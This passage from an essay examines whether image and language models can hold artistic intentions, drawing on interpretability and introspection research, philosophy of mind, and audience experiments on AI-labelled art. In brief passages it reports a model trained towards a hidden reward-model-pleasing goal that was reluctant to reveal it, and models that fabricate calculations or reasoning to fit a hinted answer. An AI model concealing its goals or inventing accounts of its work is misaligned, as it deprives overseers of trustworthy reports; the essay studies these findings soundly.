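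For language models they used a looser version of this idea. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, some with feedback on every token and others with feedback on a single random token in each text. A classifier learned to identify from a copy's activations which kind of training it had received. On models trained with a different set of problems, the classifier still ranked single-token, ten-token and full training in the right order, so it had picked up how often the training gave feedback. All the copies were learning to do mathematics, so the experiment couldn't show whether a classifier can tell one goal from another, such as a preference for gold from a preference for grey.

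### Where to look in an image model

Diffusion models allow a similar inquiry, because whoever runs one can stop it partway and inspect what it has made so far. The network's estimate of the noise implies an estimate of the finished picture. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives

estimated picture = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · estimated noise) / √aₜ

Early in the process, a diffusion model's estimate of the finished picture is a blur, an average over the many pictures that could still emerge. An observer can compute this estimate at every step and note when a tower moves to one side or the light turns gold.

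An early appearance is weaker evidence of an intention in a picture than in a poem, though, because a blurred gold sky is already a rough version of the output, while the word "rabbit" was active before any part of the line existed. The random noise at the start comes even earlier. If the program adds no further noise on the way, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the whole picture, and different starting noise will usually give a different layout. But the noise is not an intention about layout, because it does nothing to preserve that layout if someone interferes.

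We would learn more by testing whether a model adapts to a change. An observer could let it begin an image of a lighthouse at dusk, paint the sky grey halfway through, and let it continue. A model that aims at warm light might move the warmth to the lamp or the windows, while one without that aim should finish an ordinary grey evening. Photographs of grey evenings often include lit windows too, so the observer would have to run the same test on the base model and see whether the tuned model adds more warmth.

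Changing an internal feature for gold is a more direct intervention than repainting the sky. An observer could suppress the feature at one step and see whether later steps restore it. If the gold returns, some other part of the network must still be promoting it, and the first possible cause to check is the prompt.

### Asking systems to explain their aims

Researchers in computational creativity, who build programs meant to be creative, wanted their systems to explain themselves long before anyone could examine a language model's internal states for rhymes. *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (Botelho, 2021) reviews their arguments. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton expect that people will not consider a system creative if it cannot explain its own creative intentions. Ventura doubts that having goals is enough, since the designer may have supplied them. He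 and others look for a system whose internal process correlates with its products and which can use that correlation to explain them.

A language model can easily write a fluent explanation of what the artist was aiming at in any picture, including one the model had no part in making. It is more difficult to produce an explanation that correlates with the process that made the work.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a simple case in which a model's explanation of its answer differs from how it computed the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Inside the network, one path had estimated the sum at about 92, while another had computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to add through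 a separate process, so its explanation need not match its method.

The explanation can also influence the steps meant to support the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers found no trace of a calculation. When the user hinted at the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to it. Maar and colleagues cite similar results from other groups, in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote reasoning that justified it.

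Such errors are harder to catch in art. Suppose Claude had explained that it chose "rabbit" because the word rhymes with "grab it" and goes well with a carrot. That explanation would fit the couplet whether the model had chosen the word at the line break or at the last moment, so it would not be evidence of which had happened.

### A word placed in the model's mouth

An intervention can show whether a model's statement depends on its earlier internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted known concepts into models' activations and measured the effect on the models' reports about themselves. In one experiment, the researcher put a word into the model's reply, and the model then had to judge whether it had meant the word. According to KDnuggets' summary of the paper, which has the same title, the model was more likely to accept the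 word as intended if the researcher had injected a matching concept before the word appeared.

The text of the conversation is the same either way, so rereading it cannot by itself explain why the model's answer changes. The answer must depend partly on activations from before the word. That is more than the addition example would lead us to expect. But the model may have accepted the word only because the injected concept made it seem to fit its surroundings better, without keeping any record of what it had been about to write.

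In this experiment, the researcher supplied both the word and the state that the model treats as its intention, so the state did not produce the word. The model's "yes" therefore shows at most that a matching concept was active beforehand, not that the concept caused the output. People who ask a model whether it meant the golden light in its poem usually want to know what caused it to appear there.

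How often such reports succeed depends heavily on the conditions. Lindsey's abstract describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models noticed injected concepts at a moderate rate and never reported one that was not there. The ability was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role, which developers train after the main training on text. Macar and colleagues conclude that this later training largely brings out the ability.

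The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, although its internal layers showed clear signs of having detected the injection. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The information it recovered about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also rose, from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally likely. A model's denial that it had an aim is therefore poor evidence that it had none.

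Developers can also train models directly to report their internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts and correctly named one, "volcano", that had not come up in that training. This shows that a model's reports can follow its internal states when it is trained to make them do so. Most models have had no such training on questions about their taste in pictures or poems.

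### What a model can report

Accurate reports may be possible for only part of what happens inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method, the Jacobian lens, for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Leaving out a normalising step, it scores every word in the vocabulary as

scores = W · J · h

Here h stands for the activations at some layer. J describes how a small change in h affects the final layer, at the same point in the text or later, averaged over a thousand texts. W is the matrix the model uses to turn final-layer activations into scores for words. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model could talk about in general, rather than what it is about to write.

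The method revealed a small set of concepts that models can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of processing that they can't report. When researchers inserted text that went against a model's preferences into its reply, the lens showed the word "BUT". The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that developers had trained to appease the biases of reward models. In an experiment Anthropic describes, a variant of Claude trained towards the same hidden goal was reluctant to reveal it when asked.

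That goal is quite similar to the one we might attribute to an image generator tuned on a preference scorer, which makes the experiment a useful precedent. But the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, so they could recognise the relevant words. Someone looking for an unknown taste would have to decide which of many active concepts mattered. The taste might also lie in processing that is never expressed in words. A model could reliably favour lines with a certain rhythm and still explain that preference incorrectly.

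However, training a model to make statements may change its behaviour. In another experiment with the same method, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations. The lens showed concepts such as "honest" in those conversations, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

This gives some support to a proposal by Botelho and three colleagues, who argue that a program could become an intentional agent by working out which goals would have caused its past behaviour and then adopting them. For example, a system might look back on its lighthouse pictures, decide that it had been aiming for warmth, and choose warm pictures from then on. It would then have acquired that aim by attributing it to itself, even if the aim had played no part in the earlier pictures.

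### A statement made in advance

If a model states its aim before it makes the work, an observer can check the statement against the work. The observer should save the statement, then impose constraints that the model did not know about when it stated its aim. The statement should be specific enough for the observer to predict what will change.

Take the generator that chooses gold for 70% of its lighthouses, where the four palettes are gold, rust, grey and blue. Suppose it is a system that can also write, and it states that it aims at warmth. The observer now forbids gold. If the base model uses the other three palettes equally often, imitation predicts one third for each. An aim at warmth predicts more rust, while an aim at gold in particular makes no prediction about the rest. If the system chooses rust 60% of the time and grey and blue 20% each, the gain over imitation is

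0.6 × log(0.60 / 0.333) + 0.4 × log(0.20 / 0.333) = 0.148 nats

Twenty such pictures would typically favour warmth over imitation by about 19 to 1.

The statement should not be in the prompt when the system makes these pictures. If it is, the system may follow it as it would any user's request for warm colours, and a stranger's statement would work just as well. Leaving it in the prompt instead tests whether the system acts consistently with what it has said. In many products, a language model writes the statement and also sends prompts to a separate image generator. The statement may then describe how the language model tends to write prompts, so the observer should check whether the rust comes from words that the language model added.

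The observer also needs to compare the system's prediction with that of a critic who has seen only its earlier pictures. The critic would write down what they think the system is aiming at and predict what it will do without gold. If the system's prediction is more accurate than the critic's, its statement probably draws on something that the earlier pictures did not reveal. If the critic does just as well, the statement may be accurate, but the observer could have learned as much from the pictures.

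## Whether a successful attribution shows a real artistic intention

Suppose a system that writes and makes pictures passes every test an observer could set for an aesthetic goal. It says in advance that it is aiming for warmth, and it uses rust colors when the observer forbids gold. An internal feature for warmth becomes active before the picture forms, and suppressing that feature makes the picture colder. Someone could accept all this and still ask whether the system really intends its pictures to be warm or only behaves as if it did. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a further question, and those who think it is disagree about what would answer it.

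### Dennett and Searle

Dennett thinks that once an attribution succeeds, there is nothing further to find out about whether the intention is real. In a passage that Linson quotes, he counts a chess computer as an intentional system because the stance works on it, not because it "really and truly has beliefs and desires (whatever that would be)". Dennett traces the idea to loggers in the Maine woods, who would say that a young spruce wanted to spread its limbs. He would rather count the tree as a very poor sort of intentional system than draw a line above which such attributions become objectively true. On this view, the system that turns to rust, the spruce and a human painter differ only in how much the attribution helps us predict what they do.

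The American philosopher John Searle distinguishes real intentions from as-if ones and thinks computers have only the second kind. In his best-known argument, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer strings of Chinese characters with other strings. His answers convince the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding, however good the output. By the same reasoning, a generator that adjusts numbers until the picture turns rust-colored has only an as-if intention, which we attribute to it because doing so is useful.

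In a related argument, which Nanay (2006) sets out, Searle holds that human thoughts are in themselves about things, whereas a computer's states are about things only because its programmer's thoughts are. The word "lighthouse" likewise refers to lighthouses only because people use it that way. If Searle is right, the aim of warmth would really belong to the developers, or perhaps to the people whose ratings they used.

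Dennett answers the Chinese Room with what he calls the standard reply in AI. The man is only one part of the system, and a system with enough internal complexity could work in the same way as a human mind. Dennett answers the argument about programmers by claiming that human intentions are derived too. His first example is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine, designed to accept quarters. If somebody ships it to Panama, it will also accept quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock. Whether it is then making mistakes or correctly recognising balboas depends on what its new owners chose it for, not on anything inside the tester. Dennett then imagines a person who wants to sleep until the 25th century and builds a robot to guard the capsule. The robot will have to make its own plans for four hundred years, though all its purposes derive from the sleeper's.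 Dennett thinks people stand in much the same relation to their genes.

Genes don't intend anything, so it is unclear what people could have derived from them. Dennett acknowledges that this difficulty looks embarrassing, and Nanay argues that Dennett has misunderstood how natural selection works. But part of Dennett's reply doesn't depend on genes. A generator's preference for warmth can be real even though it came from human raters, like the taste a student learns from a teacher.

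The coin tester also suggests a limit on which aims we should attribute to a generator. Suppose a satirist chooses a generator tuned to make pretty holiday pictures because their relentless prettiness suits a mock travel brochure. The pictures now serve as parody, but saying that the generator aims at parody doesn't help us predict them any better than saying that it aims at prettiness. It seems better to attribute the parody to the satirist.

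More pictures could not settle the dispute between Dennett and Searle, because both would expect the same ones. Someone who only wants to predict a generator's output doesn't need to settle it, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the generator meant anything by the golden light.

### The same behaviour from a different process

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) takes a position between these two. He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every situation they might face, yet only one of them be intelligent. Unlike Searle, he doesn't appeal to biology. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism"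 to conclude from this that Martians are not intelligent.

Block criticizes the idea behind the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stricter definition, under which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

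He then describes a machine that meets the definition without being intelligent. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but the only intelligence involved is the programmers'.

A similar machine could hold a picture for every possible prompt, all chosen in advance by a painter who loves warm light. If an observer asked for fog or fishing boats, or forbade gold, the machine would return the picture the painter had chosen for that prompt. It would score high on any measure of goal-directedness that uses only the outputs. Yet it would only be looking up pictures, and most people would say that the love of warm light was the painter's.

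What action a movement counts as can depend on its mental cause. In Block's example, a series of movements that would be a throw if it had one mental cause might be a dance to get the ants off if it had another. Similarly, an arm movement that leaves a streak of gold on a canvas could be a brush stroke or a swipe at a wasp.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. It compares the machine to a man who courts someone by reciting love poetry that a friend whispers to him. We can tell that the poetry isn't his by noticing where his lines come from, without examining his brain.

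A follower of Dennett could also object that nobody could build the machine. If a hundred-word poem allowed just ten sensible choices at each word, a complete list of such poems would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any system that fits inside a computer and handles new requests must be exploiting regularities. Sensible behaviour over a wide range of new situations is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that a system does more than look up its answers.

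Block can accept that, because he claims only that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. His argument gives us a reason to care how a model arrives at a rhyme, even when planning and improvising would produce the same couplet. But he rules out only one kind of process, and doesn't show which kind would amount to intending a picture to be warm.

### A character's taste

With language models, the goal may belong to a character that the model produces. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write as a gloomy Victorian poet, and the poems are full of rain. "It aims at gloom" will predict the poems well until the user asks for greetings cards instead. We would not attribute the gloom to the model, just as we would not attribute a taste for murder to an actor playing Macbeth. The helpful assistant is also a role, since developers train models to answer that way, so if the assistant says it loves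 golden light, the love may be part of the role.

An observer can test whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it plays by changing the role. Suppose that 40% of the training pictures are gold, as in the earlier example, and that a language model choosing the palettes picks gold 70% of the time as the assistant but 40% as any other character. The other three palettes are equally common in each case. The gain over imitation is then 0.184 nats for the assistant and zero for every other character. The goal explains what the assistant does, but attributing it to the model as a whole would lead to wrong predictions about the other characters. If the preference appeared in every role, it would be better to attribute the goal to the model.

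Dennett thought a character could have intentions in the full sense. *Machine art or machine artists?* (Linson, 2016) retells Dennett's story of a machine that writes novels "without a shred of consciousness". Dennett puts the machine into a robot that narrates its own life, so when someone locks it in a closet, it says "I am locked in the closet!" He sees no reason to call this narrative fiction. On his account, a human brain also works without knowing what it is doing, and creates a self in the process.

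Linson objects that we need context to tell a person from a fictional figure, just as we need to know we are in a theatre to understand that a threat on stage is not real. He thinks we would accept the robot as a person only if we mistook it for a human being or already knew that it had something like a human design and upbringing.

The robot in Dennett's story tells a narrative that matches what happens to it, whereas the Victorian poet's account of walking on a wet moor matches nothing that happened. An assistant that says it aims at warmth is somewhere in between. It may have no life to narrate, but it makes pictures, and an observer can check its stated aim against them.

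### One note rather than another

Linson argues that even a complete account of an artist's goals might leave out much of what people value in art. The intentional stance explains actions on the timescale of playing a solo or flying a plane, and it treats anything smaller as a means to them. Linson borrows an example from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Pilots learn to scan their instruments in a fixed order, and flying instructors believed they followed this order themselves. When Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flights, they found no rule. The intentional stance explains the scanning by the aim of keeping the plane in the air, and which dial the pilot looked at first makes no difference to that explanation.

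Dennett likewise sees no significance in which of several identical soup cans a shopper picks, since any of them would do. Linson rejects this view for music. Suppose the harmony, the style and the shape of a solo leave a player with two equally good notes. From the intentional stance, choosing between them is like choosing between soup cans, but a listener may find the chosen note hauntingly beautiful and want to know why it matters.

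Linson discusses an interview from about 1964 in which the critic Leonard Feather asked the jazz musician Eric Dolphy what his lines were based on, if not on chords. Dolphy replied that he could play every note he liked, but only if he could hear it, and that he had come to hear more notes as he went on playing. He denied that the notes were random. Linson concludes that a note gets part of its meaning from the whole life of the person who plays it. Taking the expressive stance means interpreting small choices against that background. Two players who choose the same note in the same situation would still express different things.

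Listeners don't need to know the player's biography, because they already make assumptions about what it is like to be a person who plays, and new information can correct those assumptions. At a 1997 exhibition in Kassel, visitors could look at an abandoned railway track without realising that the weeds on it were art. The artist Lois Weinberger had planted fast-growing foreign weeds that could overrun the native ones already there. Visitors who learned this could find irony in what had seemed to be neglect, though the track looked the same as before.

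This argument concerns the part of an output that a goal leaves unexplained. If a scorer rates two notes equally, the choice between them adds nothing to the measured gain. In a language model, the program settles such ties with a random number, which no life experience has shaped.

However, if Dolphy's life made one note more likely than the other, someone who knew enough about him could have predicted his choice. If his life made no difference, the choice was as accidental as the model's. Linson would presumably answer that he is explaining what the note means, not why it occurred, which is why he says that even identical notes can differ. That seems reasonable, but it also means that the expressive stance doesn't compete with a goal-based explanation of what a generator does.

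### What Linson allows machines

Linson's later paper explains that identical works can differ because of their origins. He draws on the philosopher Arthur Danto, who imagined an exhibition of red squares that all look alike, though one is a historical painting, another is a still life, and another is not art at all. Linson also borrows Dennett's example of a lost piece by Bach that turns out to open with the tune of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer", and he adds a crude robot that produces the same tune at random. Neither Bach nor the robot is alluding to the song, because Bach lived too early to know it and nothing in the robot's design enables it to make an allusion.

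Linson concludes that today's machine art expresses its designers. They decided that the machine was ready for the public, and if it has an internal critic, they set the critic's standards. They therefore bear the aesthetic responsibility for what the machine produces, even if they have no idea beforehand what that will be.

Linson does not rule out machine artists. If a robot talked convincingly about its childhood, he would want to know, before treating it as a person, whether it had had something like a childhood or had been switched on for the first time that morning. He would also want to know whether it could have experiences, make judgements and reflect, or was merely using a look-up table. A robot that had grown up among people and had those capacities could develop a conscience, by which he means a general sense, formed by experience, of how one ought to act. If it did, its paintings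 would be its own, whatever its designers had done.

These conditions require far more than predictive success, because a generator could pass every test of whether it aims for warmth without having grown up anywhere.

Linson's claim about designers fits some systems better than others. His own improvising machine might well express the experience of the musician who built it. But hundreds of engineers and raters shape a large image model, as does everyone whose pictures went into its training data, so it is hard to say whose experience its golden lighthouse would express.

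### Software that cannot decline

McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019), in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, object that art software cannot choose whether to make art. A human artist can stop painting or never begin, but a program written to generate pictures can only generate pictures, a position they compare to slavery. Writing after the sale of the *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, they think it may be literally true to say that an AI created such a work, but that this gives the program little more credit than we give a word processor for a letter.

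McCormack and colleagues say that the software lacks "the intentional stance", their name for mental properties that might lead a system to consider making art. In Dennett's sense, an observer takes the stance towards a system, so the system itself can't have or lack it. But their objection doesn't depend on the term. They borrow a distinction from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of creativity, between systems that organise themselves, as living bodies do, and agents with free will. They accept that generative systems have some autonomy of the self-organising kind, but find no evidence of free will in the networks that made the portrait. They say a machine could in principle have free will, but it would probably have to choose to make art without being programmed to.

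The objection seems to conflate an intention to make art with an intention about what the art should be like. In his first years at Leipzig, Bach had to supply music for church services nearly every week. His job determined whether there would be a cantata on Sunday, but he still chose the counterpoint. McCormack and colleagues could point out that Bach had accepted the job and could have left it. That matters to whether he was free or should be called an artist, but much less to whether he intended a particular chorus to sound joyful.

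The tests would be better if they also let the system decline to make a picture. Suppose a system can return a blank canvas without penalty, and does so mostly when the available materials rule out anything warm. Those refusals, like rejected drafts, would be evidence that the system aims at warmth, which finished pictures alone couldn't provide. A refusal that developers trained into the system for safety reasons would not be evidence of its taste.

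### Creativity without intention

In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue that a system can be creative without intending anything. Many philosophers have held that a creative agent must act on goals that it consciously represents and desires. They added this condition mainly to exclude accidents. In Berys Gaut's example, someone knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful picture. The picture is original and valuable, but nobody has been creative. Some philosophers also argue that calling people creative praises them, and that we shouldn't praise people for what they aren't responsible for.

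Pearson and colleagues reply that people now call generative AI creative while denying that it has intentions. They found that the phrase "creative AI" rose sharply in Google's collection of books from about 2017, and increased recently in a 23.5-billion-word collection of online news. They admit that some of these writers may be denying that AI is creative, or only reporting the debate. A more serious problem is that "creative AI" often just means AI for creative work, as "creative software" does. Their better evidence is that several philosophers, including Peter Langland-Hassan, call these systems creative while explicitly not attributing intentions to them.

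Langland-Hassan compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The strings harmonise when someone strums them, and not by accident, though the guitar intends nothing. Pearson and colleagues like the comparison but think it sets too weak a standard, since a machine that made one good painting and then broke down could have done so by luck. They require a creative *ability*, meaning an internal organisation that could produce new, valuable and surprising things repeatedly and not by chance.

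We can infer such an ability from repeated success, unpredictability that stays within bounds, adaptation to obstacles, knowledge of what the designers built the system to do, an intention stated in advance, or a good explanation afterwards, though none of these is essential. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but we know that she planned it and worked through the difficulties, so we can be confident that *Wuthering Heights* was not a fluke. Treating intentions as evidence explains why people care about them without making them a requirement. It also preserves some of the link between creativity and praise, since calling a generator creative would express approval of what it can do without implying that it deserves credit.

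This answer to Gaut's example works well, and it requires much less evidence than Searle or Linson would. Pearson and colleagues say that if a black box kept producing masterpieces, we would call it creative because of that consistency. The weakness is that creative ability has no particular content, so knowing that a generator has it doesn't tell us whether to expect gold or grey.

Pearson and colleagues still require the system to produce its work in a "goal-directed (i.e., non-random)" way, and they count the end points of a program as goals. But something can be non-random without having a goal, like a loaded die or a base model that reproduces the colours of its training pictures. They assume that today's generators have no conscious intentions, and they take no side on whether a system could have intentions without being conscious. Either way, their argument gives us a reason to call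 a generator creative, but not to think that it has an aesthetic goal.

### Authors that readers construct

A critic who wants to know what the golden light means may need even less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* describes several theories on which a work can have a meaning its maker never intended, though the most popular view is still that the artist's actual intention at least helps determine the meaning.

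Jerrold Levinson defends hypothetical intentionalism, on which a work means whatever a suitably informed audience would most reasonably suppose the artist to have intended. Readers who know the background to Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* will suppose that he was attacking callousness towards the Irish poor, not recommending that they sell their children as food. The supposition doesn't have to be true. If a private diary showed that the artist had meant something else, Levinson would say that the work's meaning hadn't changed. Critics of this view find it odd to keep a hypothesis we know to be false.

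Levinson's view requires less evidence than establishing the actual intention would, but it may do little to support attributing an artistic intention to a generator. His audience has to know the public facts about how the work was made, including that an image model made it. An audience that agrees with Searle will suppose that only the person who typed the prompt intended anything. Levinson also wants the audience to respect the artist's intention to make a certain kind of thing, since a list of groceries means something different as an experimental story than as a shopping list. The intention that a generated picture should count as art will usually come from whoever decided to exhibit it.

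Other philosophers attribute the intention to an author whom the reader constructs from the work. The idea goes back to the critic Wayne Booth, who called this figure the implied author. If a novel seems to condemn war, its implied author condemns war, whatever the novelist thought. A critic can therefore attribute melancholy to the implied author of a generated poem. Because the critic is making no claim about how the poem was produced, nothing about the model's training or activations could prove the critic wrong. Paisley Livingston objects that, under this theory, critics would interpret two works that look the same alike, even if one followed a careful plan and the other came out of an uncontrolled process. Researchers who look inside a model for a planned rhyme are trying to detect that difference.

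Kendall Walton's work suggests a reply. The apparent artist depends on how a work appears to have been made, and that appearance depends partly on what viewers know. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a painting's orderly passages may look eerie or accidental if its label says that the painter was very drunk, but deliberate if the label describes months of careful work. A label saying that a model made the picture from a four-word prompt would presumably change the apparent artist too. On this view, the critic needs some information about how the work was made, but still not the truth about anyone's intentions, because a false label would shape the apparent artist just as well as a true one if viewers believed it.

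The difference between interpreting a work and explaining it is clearest with mistakes. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Dr Watson's war wound is in his arm in one story and his thigh in another. A hypothetical intentionalist can interpret the stories as saying only that he has a wound somewhere on his body, not that he has an impossible one. Similarly, a generated picture might show a lighthouse whose shadow falls towards the sun. A critic who postulates an artist might see menace in the shadow, and that might be the most rewarding way to look at the picture. Someone who knows that the model often gets shadows wrong will expect the same error in a picture of a bus stop. If the bus stop's shadow also falls towards the sun, the critic's interpretation of the lighthouse can still be right, but the generator was not aiming at menace.

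## What statements of intention do for audiences

In *Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong*, Guo and colleagues write that a generator whose output people can explain will probably improve the audience's aesthetic experience. If a gallery put a card beside a generated picture of a lighthouse saying that the system was aiming for warmth, they would expect the card to help. They also think that naming AI systems as authors or co-authors will probably help people appreciate generative art, and that this is harmless as long as nobody holds the systems morally responsible.

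These are predictions about how people react, so experiments can test them. Psychologists have already varied what people believe about who made a picture and whether the maker meant anything by it. They have also tested what a title adds.

### One picture, two labels

In the simplest experiments, researchers show people the same pictures but tell some viewers that a person made them and others that AI did. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of many such experiments that groups the ratings by which part of the viewing experience they measured.

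| Part of the experience | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small and negative |
| Feelings, including beauty and liking | 27 | 94 | Small and negative |
| Meaning, including the maker's intent and skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate and negative |

The results varied widely between studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that older people reacted more negatively than younger ones, and that online experiments found a stronger bias than laboratory or gallery ones. In some settings the bias nearly disappeared. De Rooij therefore doubts that it is a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

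Two other projects examined the reasons for this bias. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people. Viewers liked the same work less when it was labeled as AI-made because they thought it less creative and so felt less awe. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people. Readers gave lower ratings when they believed an AI model had written or helped write a text, and the effect depended on how authentic the text seemed to them.

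This evidence gives Guo and colleagues a reasonable case. The AI label most harms judgements of meaning, including judgements of what the maker intended, so a card that states an intention might undo some of the harm. But the card also presents the system as the maker. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments had described AI as an autonomous artist, although artists typically use it as a material, and that this description may provoke stronger reactions by suggesting that machines will replace people. If that is right, crediting the system as an author could reduce appreciation of a picture more than the stated intention increases it.

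Audiences may also prefer to credit a person. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* describes a study in which researchers led people to believe the film composer Hans Zimmer had used AI to write music. His reputation suffered, but his fame made people more likely to assume he had relied less on the AI.

### Whether viewers think a machine can mean anything

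*Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2023) reports two experiments, with 176 and 381 people, and proposes that people value AI art less because they ascribe less mind to AI. The paper uses "mind" to mean both agency, which is roughly the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. A statement of intention could plausibly lead audiences to ascribe more agency to a system. Visitors who learn that a system switches to rust when someone forbids gold may well think it is pursuing a goal, but that would give them no reason to think it feels anything.

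Mikalonytė and Kneer (2021), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, report two experiments, with 693 people in total, on whether people consider robots' paintings art and robots artists. They varied whether a person or an AI-driven robot made a painting, whether it was made intentionally or by accident, and whether it was abstract or representational. Participants judged the robot's paintings to be art about as often as the human ones. They were much less willing to call the robot an artist, partly because they were less inclined to attribute artistic intentions to it. Describing a later study, Mikalonytė and Kneer write that people will sometimes call an object art even if nobody made it intentionally.

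Guo and colleagues suggest testing whether people who undervalue AI art also tend to deny that AI can be an author. Mikalonytė and Kneer's results make it less likely that these attitudes always go together, since people accepted the paintings as art without accepting the robot as an artist. However, they asked whether the paintings were art, and someone can agree that a painting is art without enjoying it. Even a correlation would not show whether persuading people that a system is an author would make them like its pictures more.

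Some viewers attribute intentions to image generators without encouragement. PsyPost's *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human and AI made art* describes a study in which people looked at works by humans and by AI, some of them mislabeled. In 43% of cases, they thought the creator had not meant to convey any emotion. They gave this answer most often for correctly labeled AI works, though not always. An audience for the lighthouse will therefore probably include some people who already suppose that the system meant something and some whom no card would convince.

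### Titles that nobody meant

Statements about human artists affect how people judge their work. In *Cognitive Constraints on the Visual Arts* (2011), Jucker and Barrett proposed that people treat a work of art as a kind of message, and that understanding what the artist meant is crucial to appreciating it. Jucker, Barrett and Wlodarski (2014) tested this idea in *I Just Don't Get it*, in four experiments with 505 adults. In the first, people used what they were told about the maker's intentions to decide whether an object was art. One item was a photograph, which Jucker shows on the website *Cognition and Visual Art*. People were more likely to call it art if the researchers said it was taken on purpose than if they said it was an accident.

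Two further experiments resemble the gallery card more closely. When Jucker and colleagues added titles that seemed to clarify the artist's message, people understood the works better and liked them more. In the last experiment, people liked paintings more when they believed the artist had invested a lot in them. These results are the strongest support for Guo and colleagues' prediction, because they show that learning about an apparent intention can increase liking as well as understanding.

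A title can seem to clarify a picture's message even when the picture has none. In *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019) took titles from a website that strings together words common in the art world, producing phrases such as "The Deaf Echo". They made abstract pictures with online drawing tools that behaved partly at random and gave the user only rough control. In the first study, 200 students saw 142 of these pictures, about half of them with a random title, and rated how profound each one was on a scale of 1 to 5. The pictures averaged 2.60 with a title and 2.31 without. The standardised effect size, which is the difference relative to the spread of the ratings, was 0.43.

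Perhaps any title would have had the same effect, by suggesting that somebody had taken trouble over the picture. To test this, Turpin and colleagues added mundane titles such as "Canvas 8" in their second study, with 218 students. The third study, with 200 students, also included 71 abstract works by artists, taken from the website of the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The table gives the average ratings.

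| Pictures | Random profound title | Mundane title | No title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated (second study) | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Computer-generated (third study) | 2.34 | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| By artists (third study) | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

Mundane titles made almost no difference. In the second study, random profound titles had an effect of 0.55 compared with no title and 0.50 compared with a mundane title. In the third study, a random title closed about two-fifths of the gap between an untitled computer picture and an untitled work from the museum.

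The students may have been rating the title as well as the picture. When they rated the titles alone in the second study, the profound ones averaged 3.49 and the mundane ones 1.77. But if they had averaged title and picture, the mundane titles should have pulled the ratings clearly below those for untitled pictures, which did not happen.

The makers of the museum works presumably had intentions, which a random title could match only by luck. Random titles still made those works seem more profound. So if the gallery's card makes the lighthouse seem deeper, that isn't evidence that the system was aiming for warmth. Jucker and colleagues' results aren't evidence of this either, since a title could increase liking and a sense of understanding just by seeming to explain the work.

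Turpin and colleagues' result is limited because they measured profundity rather than enjoyment, and because a three-word title doesn't explicitly say what anyone was trying to do. A visitor can compare "It aims for warmth" with the picture, but "The Deaf Echo" is too vague for that, which may be part of why it makes a picture seem more profound.

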